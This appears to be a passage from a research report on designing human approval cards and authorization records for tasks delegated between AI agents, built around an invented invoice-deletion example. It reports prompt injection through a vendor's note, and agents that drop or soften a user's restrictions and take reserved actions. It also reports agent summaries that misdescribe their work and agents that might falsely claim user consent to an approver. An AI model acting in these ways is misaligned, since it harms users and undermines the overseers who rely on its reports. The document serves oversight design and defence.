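Catching more harmful tasks would barely improve these odds. Even if the checker flagged all 50, only 9% of its warnings would be right. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the checker flagged 0.5% of harmless tasks instead of 5%, nearly half of its warnings would be right.

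If two checkers made their mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would raise the share to 62%, but they would miss 19% of harmful tasks instead of 10%. Two language models reading the same request would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

A warning that is right 8% of the time is still informative, because a flagged task is about 16 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But an approver who investigates and finds nothing eleven times out of twelve may stop investigating. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. An approver who did the same here, and couldn't tell true warnings from false ones, would act on 8% of the warnings and stop about four of the 45 harmful tasks.

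The incident reports suggest that frequent prompts have a similar effect on people who use agents. Zhong and colleagues concluded that too many uninformative prompts lead users to allow everything, and that repeated requests to run a command outside the protected environment lead them to turn the protection off. The reports can't show how many users reacted this way, or how much of the reaction was due to false alarms rather than the number of prompts.

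People do heed some warnings, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013. Chrome and Firefox users clicked through fewer than a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate. Certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, which may explain part of the difference, although the warnings also differed in other ways.

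This suggests that a warning should give the approver the checker's finding instead of a verdict. The warning "Dangerous request" would be wrong in eleven cases out of twelve. "This request includes 28,600 files that are not on the list" is true even if the extra access turns out to be harmless, and the approver can verify it in seconds. Only findings that are usually right or especially serious should interrupt the approver. Weaker ones should appear as ordinary lines on the card.

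The screen also needs careful wording when the checker raises no warning. In the example, the checker fails to flag five of the 50 harmful tasks, so a green "Safe" label would be false for those five. A label such as "No problem found in the file list; backup not checked" lets the approver see what is left to examine.

Clearer instructions to agents can also prevent some false alarms. In the experiments on handover notes, the agents' instructions originally included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." The researchers replaced it with a sentence that required approval only for actions where the rules or the user's request called for it. The number of test runs with unnecessary approval requests fell from 278 to 112.

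## Arranging the review card: what experiments show

A card with every fact discussed so far would take too long to read, so a company has to choose what the approver sees first and what to put behind a link. In a direct test of that choice, published in November 2026, people judged the same kinds of request on four different screens. The requests came from a single agent, so applying the results to tasks passed between agents is an inference.

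### Four screens for the same requests

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 people decided whether an agent's next action should go ahead. Each person used one of the four screens, with 20 people per screen, and judged 12 requests after two practice rounds. Six of the 12 requests broke a restriction the user had set. The 960 decisions concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. Some requests came at the end of a 12-step workflow.

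In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name. An approver can recognise the problem only if they know what the user asked for and how the agent made the file.

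| Screen | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action |
| Exact action | The description, plus the actual details of the call, such as the file and recipient |
| Chronological log | All of that, plus the user's original instructions and every earlier step in order of time |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated |

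Each screen produced 120 decisions on unsafe requests and 120 on legitimate ones.

| Result | Conventional prompt | Exact action | Chronological log | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension accuracy | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
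| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

With the conventional prompt, which resembles what many agents show today, people approved more than half of the requests they should have refused. Even with the best screen, they approved almost one in four.

The better screens also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which matters because most real requests are harmless. Suppose again that 1 request in 200 is harmful, and that approvers behave as they did in the study. Out of 10,000 requests, approvers using the consequence screen would let through about 12 harmful ones, compared with about 28 for those using the conventional prompt. They would also refuse about 1,410 harmless requests instead of 830. Stopping about 15 more harmful tasks may be worth 580 extra refusals when the tasks are permanent deletions, but not when they only add labels to files. The estimate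 is rough, because people who rarely see a harmful request probably refuse less often.

### More information or better arrangement?

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the chronological log than with the conventional prompt, and another 8.3 points lower when the same facts were arranged around their consequence.

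The effect of arrangement is also less certain than it looks in the table. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, which includes zero. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90% chance that the consequence screen helped at all. A company has to choose some layout, so this is a reasonable basis for choosing one, but it doesn't establish that the consequence screen prevents mistakes.

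The intervals for the adjusted differences in comprehension (5.1 points higher) and legitimate approvals (1.7 points lower) also include zero. The evidence for a time saving is slightly stronger, with an estimate of 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds.

Which information helped is less clear. Showing the exact details of the call reduced unsafe approvals by 11.7 points. Adding the log reduced them by another 10.8 points, but the log included both the user's original instructions and the history of earlier steps, so the study doesn't show how much each contributed. Nor does it separate the effects of the four design principles combined in the consequence screen, so the case for each principle depends partly on other evidence.

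The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers through social media, and half of what the volunteers saw was harmful. An employee who sees one bad request a month may be less suspicious, though possibly better informed. The researchers didn't register their analysis in advance, and they call it exploratory. They also gave participants correct consequence statements, but the software that would write these statements in practice makes errors. The ranking of the four screens is therefore probably more useful to a designer than the exact percentages.

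### Quoting the person's original restriction

The consequence screen begins with the user's restriction, word for word, so that the approver can compare the request with what the user asked for without relying on memory. When a task is delegated, the approver may have no memory of the user's request. The accounts manager instructed the finance agent, which wrote a new message to the storage agent. An approver who sees only the second message will not see any restriction that the finance agent left out.

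This happens without any attacker. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 600 office tasks in which the user reserved certain actions. One task was to check pending vendor payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approved. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% when supervising agents split up the work and passed it to others. When a restriction was lost or weakened in those hierarchies, it happened at the first handoff more than 70% of the time. In the invoice example, that is the handoff between the finance agent and the storage agent.

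A more capable delegating agent doesn't solve this. GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the restriction in 44.7% of tasks, more than any other model, although teams made up entirely of Sol rarely took reserved actions as a result. When Sol supervised the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the teams took reserved actions in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone. A finance agent and a storage agent from different vendors could easily form the same kind of mixed team.

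Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of preserving the restriction. The first checked every call against rules derived from the user's original request and kept by software outside the chain of agents. The second passed those rules along the chain and let each agent narrow them. The first blocked at most 3.5% of the necessary calls that agents attempted, while the second blocked up to 54.5%, because delegating agents couldn't anticipate what later agents would need and narrowed the rules too far. The same reasoning suggests that the review card should quote the gate's own copy of the accounts manager's message, not whatever reached the storage agent.

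Paraphrasing a restriction can be as harmful as omitting it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, found that handoff notes often mention a restriction but make it sound optional. In their example, a missing security approval becomes a formality that someone can complete later. Agents working from one set of weakened notes chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. That rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four details: that the work must stop, what has to happen first, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. When only the instruction to stop was missing, agents chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs, while omitting any one of the other details caused none. The readers in this study were models, but a person who sees "retention rules to be considered" could also take a requirement as optional.

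Software can check that a quotation is genuine. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a delegating agent copy out each requirement exactly, and ordinary code discarded any quotation that didn't appear in the user's request. The code then signed the list so that later agents couldn't alter it unnoticed. Some unsafe results remained in tests with their main model, but a perfect list of requirements eliminated them, so they came from requirements that the agent had missed or misread before the code signed the list. A2A has no built-in field for protecting message content, so a company would have to add this check itself.

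Even a genuine quotation can therefore omit the sentence that matters. The card should link the quotation to the whole message, and somebody should decide what to show when the message is long. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* found that agents' notes sometimes contain restrictions that nobody set, so if the accounts manager set no restriction, the card should show that.

### Showing the exact action, from system records

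The next principle is to show the actual tool, file and recipient, as recorded by trusted software, and to check them again if any changes after the review. A delegated task has no exact commands to show before it starts, but the version of the request, the list of files and the access that the gate would open are already fixed. The card should label the storage agent's planned steps as a forecast.

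These facts should come from system records because the finance agent has a reason to make its request look acceptable and may also be wrong about it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, 15 language models acting as approvers caught 30% of bad requests when they read the requesting agent's description, and 98% when they read a card that trusted software built from the actual call.

Some developers already apply this to automated approvers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that decides whether the company's coding agent may take an action. This approver receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes everything else the agent wrote so that the agent can't mislead the approver by claiming, for example, that the user has already agreed. The approver performed worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose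 and the results of its tools. When it received only the tool calls, it blocked things that the user had plainly asked for. This suggests that an approver needs both the user's words and the tool call, which fits the results of the four screens.

If an agent wants to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, an approver without access to tool results can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation and leaves out tool results to keep hostile text away from the approver. A review card could show a person where the ID came from, provided that the gate recorded it.

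In Anthropic's system, when one agent delegates work to another, the first agent's instruction appears where the second would normally find the user's message, so anything it asks for looks as if the user had authorized it. Anthropic therefore runs a check at the moment of delegation, when the instruction is still recognisable as an agent's choice. A review card can create the same confusion if it puts a heading such as "Your request" above text that the finance agent wrote. Putting the accounts manager's message and the finance agent's request on separate lines, each with its author, would avoid this.

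An agent's account of its earlier work has gaps as well. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the logs of 5,851 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. Summaries are meant to leave things out, but the finance agent could write a true summary of its afternoon and omit that it had asked another agent to stop backing up the invoices.

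No log contains the reason for deleting the originals today. If the accounts manager didn't give one, the card has to show the finance agent's explanation, attributed to that agent.

### Stating the combined consequence

With a chronological log, the approver has to work out which earlier steps matter. The consequence screen shows the relevant ones in a short statement directly above the decision buttons. For the auditor's file, it shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It doesn't label this a violation, so the approver still has to compare the effect with the restriction quoted at the top.

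The relevant steps may be split among several agents. In the earlier example of the dropped backup, the backup agent and the storage agent that handles the deletion have no information about each other's requests. Only software that records both requests can connect them, and it has to search by folder as well as by task, because the two requests have different task numbers.

The researchers built such a tracker for single agents. Whenever an agent writes a file, the tracker links it to every input the agent used, because the file could contain something from any of them. This produces some unnecessary links but avoids losing a sensitive source. In a separate test without human participants, the full monitor detected 69 of 80 violations that had built up over several steps. It detected 48 without the links between files, and 16 without any record of the accumulated effects.

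Comparing the effect with the user's own restriction also improved the monitor's accuracy. Without that comparison, the monitor detected only 30 of the 80 violations, and its false alarms rose from 5 to 15 out of 120 harmless cases. A general rule such as "warn about sensitive files" evidently can't replace knowing that this user wanted only totals.

The monitor would probably do worse with delegated tasks, since a company can't usually see what happens inside a vendor's agent. With partial records, it detected 51 of the 80 violations, and when used as an automatic gate that blocks anything it can't assess, it let only 76.7% of harmless work finish.

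Consequence statements didn't help when a violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these unsafe requests with the consequence screen and 7 of 30 with the log. The numbers are small, but this weakness is worrying for delegation because each additional agent can add another step. The researchers suggest showing such a chain step by step. For the invoices, the card could list the backup request and the deletion on separate lines, each with its time, and then explain what they would mean together.

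### Linking claims to evidence without creating false confidence

An approver who can't check a consequence statement has to trust whoever wrote it, so the consequence screen lets the approver open the recorded events behind the statement and marks any missing evidence. When two agents are involved, the link to those events should also show which agent or system recorded them. "The file store counted 12,400 files at 14:02" and "The storage agent reported 12,400 files" may look alike on a card, but only the first gives the approver evidence independent of the agents.

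In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with eight models that monitored software agents. Ordinary code, rather than a model, grouped the agents' actions and linked each group to its source. In most settings, this helped the monitoring models identify consequential decisions and find the evidence for them. It is unclear whether people would benefit as much as models, which can read every linked passage, because a busy approver may not read any.

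Better-organised evidence can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the display of a web-browsing agent's work. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked them to screenshots. It marked each requirement as met (green check mark), unknown (yellow question mark) or contradicted by the evidence (red cross). Twelve employees of a large technology company each judged four finished answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

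| Result | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when someone caught a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when someone accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. So the new display helped people find errors faster but not more often, and those who missed an error were more confident that they had missed nothing. All of these results are uncertain because the study had only twelve participants. The interval for the time saving includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes it.

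Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks were partly responsible. They had added the marks by hand, following the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met also got a green mark. A review card would have the same problem if it showed "Backup: ✓" because the finance agent had mentioned a backup.

An earlier experiment in the same project suggests another cause. Participants judged answers with three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when it was a list of requirements and assumptions. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed between summaries. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. "Copy, compare, then delete" is also a reasonable process, and an approver who read it would learn nothing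 about the 28,600 unrelated files.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people working with a coding agent whose output was correct, visibly broken, or wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden ones while feeling highly confident, in some cases after running general checks that couldn't have revealed the fault. They were reviewing finished work, while an approver judges a task before it begins. False confidence may be at least as likely at that stage, since there is no result that could look wrong.

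The consequence screen doesn't seem to have caused the same problem. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between people's stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.143 with the consequence screen and 0.164 with the log (lower is better). Part of that difference may be because people made more correct decisions with the consequence screen. Another possible reason is that the screen showed only effects and the events behind them, not verdicts, so people had no check marks to rely on. Testing the same card with and without check marks could settle this.

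### A review card for the invoice request

The card below applies these findings to the invoice request. Nobody has tested it, and the whole example is invented, including the accounts manager's message. The approver reads the card from top to bottom.

| | What the card shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide by 17:00 to finish by 18:00. If nobody answers, nothing runs. | Deadline confirmed by the accounts manager; running time from earlier jobs |
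| 2 | Accounts manager, 13:40: "Move the invoices on the attached list to the archive by 18:00. Leave everything else in the folder alone." | The gate's copy of the original message |
| 3 | The storage agent, run by an outside vendor, would copy 12,400 invoices to the archive and then permanently delete the originals. | Version 1 of the request; the file store's count of the list |
| 4 | Approval as requested would also let it delete 28,600 files that are not on the list. | The file store's comparison of the list with the requested access |
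| 5 | The vendor would handle suppliers' prices and bank details, which it can already read. | The file store's permissions |
| 6 | Only a backup could restore the originals. At 13:00, the finance agent asked the backup agent to drop this folder. | The gate's log of requests to all agents |
| 7 | Unknown: whether the backup still includes this folder. The backup administrator can check. | No record found |
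| 8 | Buttons: "Ask for access to the listed files only", "Approve the copying only", "Refuse", "Approve as requested" | |

The latest decision time comes first so the approver can see whether there is time to ask questions. At 14:05, the approver has plenty of time to call the backup administrator before deciding.

The card shows the accounts manager's words before anything the agents wrote. An approver who has just read "Leave everything else in the folder alone" is likely to notice that line 4 conflicts with it. If the agent's request came first, it would set the approver's expectations, and the restriction might look like a detail to fit around the request. The quotation also raises the question of whether the accounts manager understood "move" to include permanent deletion, which no record can show.

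Line 3 describes the requested task, and line 4 describes what else the access would allow. A single sentence about "archiving invoices with access to the folder" would be shorter but would leave out the most important number.

The finance agent's 13:00 request for the backup change and the uncertainty about whether the backup agent made it come last, directly above the buttons, where the consequence screen put its statement. They are on separate lines because the gate has a record of the request but not of its outcome. Combining them into "The originals have no backup" would present a guess as a fact, and leaving out the request would hide the reason to take the uncertainty seriously.

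The card has buttons for more than approval and refusal. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several participants wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for permission, but could only accept or reject. For the invoices, the two best responses are probably to approve the copying and to ask for a narrower request. With only two buttons, an approver might approve the whole task because most of it was sensible. "Approve as requested" is last so that nobody presses it out of habit before reaching the alternatives, though a company should check whether the order affects its own approvers.

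The lines and buttons contain about 130 words, which take roughly half a minute to read at an ordinary speed. That is about as long as the median decision on the consequence screen. If the open part of the card were much longer, people would probably skip lines.

The evidence stays hidden until the approver opens it from the line it supports. Line 3 links to the list of files and the full request, line 4 to the comparison of needed, requested and existing access, and line 6 to the two log entries. AWS similarly recommends storing the full context, highlighting the key factors in the decision, and letting reviewers open the rest from the decision screen, so that they don't have to read raw logs. Separate links are better than one link to a complete log, because an approver who doubts the figure of 28,600 can check it without searching the whole log.

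The card also collapses the storage agent's planned steps and the finance agent's explanation, each under the name of the agent that wrote it. They could be useful, but they are also the parts most likely to make a bad request sound reasonable. If the finance agent started the task on its own, though, there is no human message to quote. Line 2 should then read "No person asked for this task", followed by the finance agent's explanation, because the approver has no other way to learn the task's purpose.

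The card leaves out an overall risk score, a "verified" badge, green check marks, a model's recommendation and the storage agent's estimate of its own success. All of these would give the approver a conclusion without the facts needed to question it, and the approver might stop reading there.

The lines should stay in the same places even when a request is harmless. If the requested access matched the list exactly, line 4 would read "No access beyond the listed files". If the card dropped the line instead, approvers couldn't tell whether the file store had found no extra access or had never checked.

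## What an approval permits, for how long, and what cancels it

When the approver presses "Approve the copying only", the gate has to turn that click into limits that software can check hours later. A log entry such as "approved, 14:20" isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the storage agent may run the job again tomorrow, or whether another archive agent may take over if the first goes offline.

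### The fields of an approval

Suppose the approver allows the copying at 14:20. A colleague then compares the copies with the originals, the backup administrator confirms that the nightly backup still includes the folder, and the accounts manager confirms that "move" meant deleting the originals. At 15:40, the approver allows the deletion as a separate task. The two approvals could look like this.

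| Field | Copying | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Approver and time | Named employee, 14:20 | Same employee, 15:40 |
| Version | Version 2 of the original task | Version 1 of a new task |
| Action | Copy to the archive | Delete permanently |
| Resources | The 12,400 files on the list | The same files, if nobody has changed them since the copying |
| Receiving agent | Storage agent, release 2.3.0 | Storage agent, release 2.3.0 |
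| Time limits | Start by 17:00; stop by 18:00 | Start by 16:00; access ends at 16:30 or when the task closes |
| Number of uses | One run | One run |
| May the agent pass work on? | No | No |

An approval for "one run" should define the term. Here it covers 12,400 deletions but not a second pass through the folder. If the storage agent crashes after 5,000 files, finishing the rest could reasonably count as the same run, because deleting a file twice does no extra harm. An approval for payments should count each payment, because paying a supplier twice is harmful.

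The two approvals also differ in how much they control. AGNTCY distinguishes standing authority, which an agent holds across all its tasks, from task-bound authority, which would exist for one task only. The storage agent can already read the whole folder and write to the archive, so the first approval lets it start work but gives it no new access. The file store wouldn't stop it from copying other files as well. The second approval is easier to enforce because the agent can't delete anything until the gate grants it permission to.

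AGNTCY's sample credential lists the person, the agents, the task number, the action and the service it affects. It expires half an hour after the agent paused to ask for approval. It also specifies a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it without that key. But the sample has no field for the version of the task, the number of uses or onward delegation. The missing version is probably the most serious gap, because A2A lets an agent amend a task without changing its number.

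### What A2A leaves open

A2A's "authorization required" state authorizes nothing by itself, and the working draft does not specify the scope, format, validity or revocation of whatever the approver grants. The agent's own implementation, the service that issues the credential, or an A2A extension has to define them. Two storage agents could therefore both comply with A2A while one treats a "yes" as permission for a single batch and the other treats it as permission for everything until the task closes.

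Under the draft, an agent must not assume that a credential it obtained during a pause also covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the issuer or an extension provides for that. If the finance agent writes "use the other archive folder instead" after the approval, the storage agent can't treat the approval as covering the new folder. However, A2A has no standard way to tie a credential to a task number, so the file store may be unable to detect that the storage agent has wrongly used the credential for the new folder.

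Some developers are writing extensions to fill the gap. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) describes one that uses verifiable credentials, which are signed claims that a recipient can check without contacting the issuer. A company that buys agents from several vendors would probably do better to define approvals in its own gate than to rely on every vendor to choose the same extension.

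### Answers other than yes and no

Depending on the approver's answer, the current version of the task may stay open, close, or give way to a new version.

| Answer | Effect on the version | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve as requested | Version 1 stays, and the approval refers to it | The agent may delete any of 41,000 files |
| Refuse | Version 1 closes | Nothing runs |
| Narrow the access | Version 1 closes, and version 2 waits for review | The finance agent asks for the 12,400 listed files |
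| Change the deadline | Version 1 closes, and version 2 waits for review | The accounts manager agrees to noon tomorrow |
| Ask a question | Version 1 stays open, unless the answer changes the request | "Did anyone ask for permanent deletion?" |
| Approve a first part | The gate closes version 1, approves a version 2 with only that part, and opens a new task for the rest | Copying starts, and deletion waits |

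After approving a first part of the task, the approver doesn't need to review version 2, because everything in it was already in version 1. But the part has to make sense by itself. Copying invoices without deleting the originals only leaves a harmless duplicate set, whereas taking money out of one account without paying it into another is harmful. The gate should offer partial approval only for parts the company has marked as safe to do separately.

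The review's time limit keeps running while the approver waits for an answer to a question. If the approver asks about permanent deletion at 16:50 and the accounts manager replies at 17:10, the review has already expired. Before the approver sends a question, the card should show how much time is left. It should also show who will answer, because a reply from the finance agent is only that agent's claim.

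Current proposals offer approvers fewer answers. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), a proposed protocol for confirming agents' actions, lets a person accept or reject. In *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), a person can approve or deny a request, or let it expire. As Ghumare notes, A2A allows a delegating agent to negotiate over an authorization request, but that negotiation is between agents and doesn't give the approver a set of answers to choose from. If approvers can only approve or refuse, one who wants narrower access has to refuse. The finance agent then has to guess what would be acceptable, so a refusal should at least include a reason.

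### When the approver must decide again

The approver should decide again after any change that could have altered the original decision. A change that only removes files or access usually doesn't require a new decision.

Inputs can change even if nobody edits the request. Suppose an employee corrects one of the invoices at 15:42, after it was copied. The file name is still on the list, but deleting the original would now destroy the only correct version. The deletion approval should therefore include a fingerprint of each file, so the gate can skip any file that no longer matches. The other deletions can go ahead without a new decision.

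A substitute agent needs a new approval because the approver accepted a particular vendor, whose contract covers suppliers' bank details, and another vendor's contract may not. A company could approve a few substitutes in advance. *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes granting authority to a group of sub-agents, with limits for the group and for each member. A new release of the same agent is a borderline case. Asking for approval again seems sensible before a permanent deletion but excessive before copying.

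Onward delegation raises the same question about who will do the work. *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026) lets an agent pass work on only if the original authorization allows it, and then only a strictly narrower part. Read literally, the storage agent could never hand its whole task to another agent without a new approval. That seems right, since the approver would otherwise have assessed an agent that does none of the work. A later draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also limits how many times agents can pass work along a chain.

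Agents may discover only during the work that they need more access. The Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would let a server that refuses a command describe the authorization the command requires. The agent then doesn't have to guess what to request, but it may request that access without considering whether the task needs it. The review card should show that the request follows a refusal, because the refusal may have been correct.

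An expired approval should not renew automatically, even if the request is the same. The approver relied on facts such as "the nightly backup still includes this folder", which may no longer be true. Liu and colleagues' later framework recommends that each organisation set a maximum age for consent records. Once a record passes that age, the system can reject the request or ask the person again.

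Asking for approval again too often can overload the approver. Suppose each of these five changes independently affects one task in ten, and every change sends the task back to the approver. About 41% of tasks would come back at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), and the average task would need 1.5 reviews. An approver who receives 60 new tasks an hour would then have 90 reviews to do each hour. That is the full capacity of the approver in the earlier queueing example, so the backlog would keep growing. Renewals should be quicker than first reviews if the card marks what changed, but an approver who keeps seeing nearly identical requests may stop reading them.

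Jia and Peng (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, propose reducing the interruptions by combining all the access a workflow needs into one request. For the invoices, the approver would then have to decide on the deletion before there were any copies to compare. A single request also can't cover access that nobody foresaw. *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), another Internet-Draft, starts from the observation that agents find new resources as they work and need decisions long after a person started them.

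A compromise is to approve limits, such as "these 12,400 files, by either of these two agents, before 18:00", instead of exact details. Changes within those limits then don't need another approval. Saha's protocol also prevents some pointless requests by barring the system from asking a person to approve an action whose details already break the organisation's rules. Saha recommends capping how often agents can generate approval requests, since too many could overwhelm the approver.

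### How existing proposals represent an approval

Five existing designs could supply parts of such an approval. They mostly deal with single actions or purchases, so it is an inference that they would also work for a whole delegated task.

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where users let an app access an account. It traditionally describes access with short labels such as "files.delete", a label that would be the same for 12,400 files or 41,000. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), published as RFC 9396, added a structured field, "authorization_details", that can describe access precisely. For the invoices, it could contain the action "delete" and an identifier for the list. But the field by itself doesn't show who approved the deletion or what that person saw.

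The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google launched in September 2025 for purchases made by agents, records a buyer's decision in a digitally signed statement called a mandate. In the protocol's first version, a buyer who is present signs a "cart mandate" for exact items at an exact price. A buyer who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" in advance, with limits such as a maximum price, and the agent can later buy within those limits. An approver of file deletions has a similar choice between signing a list of files and signing a rule, such as "paid invoices more than ten years old". A rule removes the need for later approvals, but the approver never sees which files it selects. Ghumare describes payment authorization as a layer beside A2A, so an A2A task doesn't come with a mandate.

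*Agent Operation Authorization* focuses on what the person saw. The authorization server, not the agent, displays the operation. The server then records the displayed text, the person's action and the time, signs the record, and includes it in the agent's credential. A related draft, *OAuth Authorization Evidence* (2026), puts the record into the structured field from RFC 9396. Liu and colleagues assume that the language model may be wrong but that the rest of the agent's software is trustworthy, which is a large assumption when the agent comes from an unfamiliar vendor.

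In Saha's design, an approval works once and has a deadline. The system evaluates the action again when the agent resumes, so an approval can't override a spending limit or emergency stop that has taken effect since. Saha criticises *Agent Operation Authorization* for recording a simple confirmation without expiry or re-evaluation. The criticism is partly fair, because the credential in Liu and colleagues' example has no limit on the number of uses, although it does expire. AADP doesn't protect against a component that requests permission for one action and performs another. Saha plans a signed permit containing a fingerprint of the exact action, for organisations that need to pass permits across a trust boundary.

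In CHEQ, the server that would carry out the action signs a description of the operation and its details. A separate confirmation server shows this description to the person and adds its own signature if they accept. The language model takes no part, so it can't misreport what the person agreed to. CHEQ also covers a chain of two agents, in which the second agent sends the confirmation link to the user through the first. The July 2025 version left the signature format undecided, and its sample object has no expiry time.

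| Proposal | What the person approves | Limits on reuse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 9396 | Access to particular resources | Depend on the credential | IETF Proposed Standard since May 2023 |
| Agent Payments Protocol | An exact purchase, or limits for a later one | Set in the mandate | Google launched it in September 2025 |
| Agent Operation Authorization | An operation that the server displays | Expiry time; narrower onward delegation, if allowed | Individual draft; the March 2026 version carried an expiry date of 17 September 2026 |
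| AADP | One action with exact details | One use, before a deadline | Individual draft, valid until 21 February 2027 |
| CHEQ | One operation with exact details | A stated requirement, without a full design | Expired; Rosenberg and colleagues last revised it in October 2025 |

RFC 9396 is the only IETF standard among them. A company building an approval gate now could use its format to describe access, then add the signed record of what the approver saw and the rule that each approval can be used only once. The company would also have to add the task's version.

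### Stopping work that has started

Suppose the deletion starts at 15:45 and the accounts manager calls at 15:50 to stop it. The gate could ask the storage agent to cancel, or it could remove the agent's delete access at the file store. Removing access is safer because it works even if the agent fails to cancel.

Revoking an approval stops the agent only when the file store next checks whether the approval is still valid. If deleting all 12,400 files takes 20 minutes, the agent deletes 620 a minute. It could therefore delete up to 3,100 more files after somebody revokes the approval if the store checks every five minutes, but at most 100 if the store checks before every batch of 100. If the agent holds a credential that lasts until 16:30 and the store never checks again, the agent will finish the job despite the revocation.

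AGNTCY's software applies its rules at each tool call, so a rule change can take effect at the next call instead of when the credential expires. Revocation is harder when several organisations are involved. *AAP* (2026), an Internet-Draft meant to complement A2A, proposes spreading revocations among them within a bounded interval. If an approval allows onward delegation, the later agents' credentials should expire no later than the original credential, and revoking the original should cancel them too.

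Stopping an agent immediately can also cause damage. If the storage agent updates an index after each batch, cutting its access mid-batch could leave the index pointing to files that no longer exist. Letting the agent finish the current batch may be better when batches are small.

The gate may be unable to determine whether the last command took effect, particularly if the connection failed. Saha requires the component carrying out the action to report this as "timeout" and forbids repeating the action unless someone can establish that the first attempt had no effect. In AADP, undoing an action also has to pass all the usual checks. These matter even for restoring deleted invoices, because a careless restoration could overwrite invoices that employees have since corrected. A permit can also state how long an action should remain reversible, so that whoever carries it out keeps what is needed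 to reverse it.

AADP assigns approval and the emergency stop to the same administrative role. Perhaps a company should let more people stop work than start it. An employee who wrongly stops the copying delays the work by an hour, but one who notices a bad deletion and has no authority to stop it must find someone who does.

### What the record must show in a dispute

Suppose an auditor asks for an invoice in March and the archived copy is corrupt. The vendor points to an approval for the deletion, but the approver remembers approving only the copying. To settle this, the company needs a record of the exact version of each request, what the card displayed, which button the approver pressed and when, and what the storage agent then did. Without a record of the display, the company couldn't tell whether the approver ignored a warning or never received one. *Agent Operation Authorization* also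 records the version of the consent screen, which would help if the company has since redesigned its card.

The record should link the person's original words to the operation they confirmed. In Liu and colleagues' example, a user asks for "something cheap" on the night of 11 November, and the system interprets this as items under $50. The draft gives two readings of "night", one running from midnight to 06:00 and the other allowing purchases until 23:59. This difference could easily cause a dispute. The agent's request to the authorization server may include a reference to the user's original message but not the message itself, so the company should keep the message.

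The company also needs a record of the rules that applied at the time. Saha requires systems to keep old versions of their policies for as long as any record refers to them. Otherwise, somebody could loosen a rule, run a deletion and restore the rule, and the log would not show it. The facts behind the decision can also change. If the card showed "backup confirmed at 15:30", the record should keep that line and its source even if the backup failed the next day, and later corrections should go in new entries.

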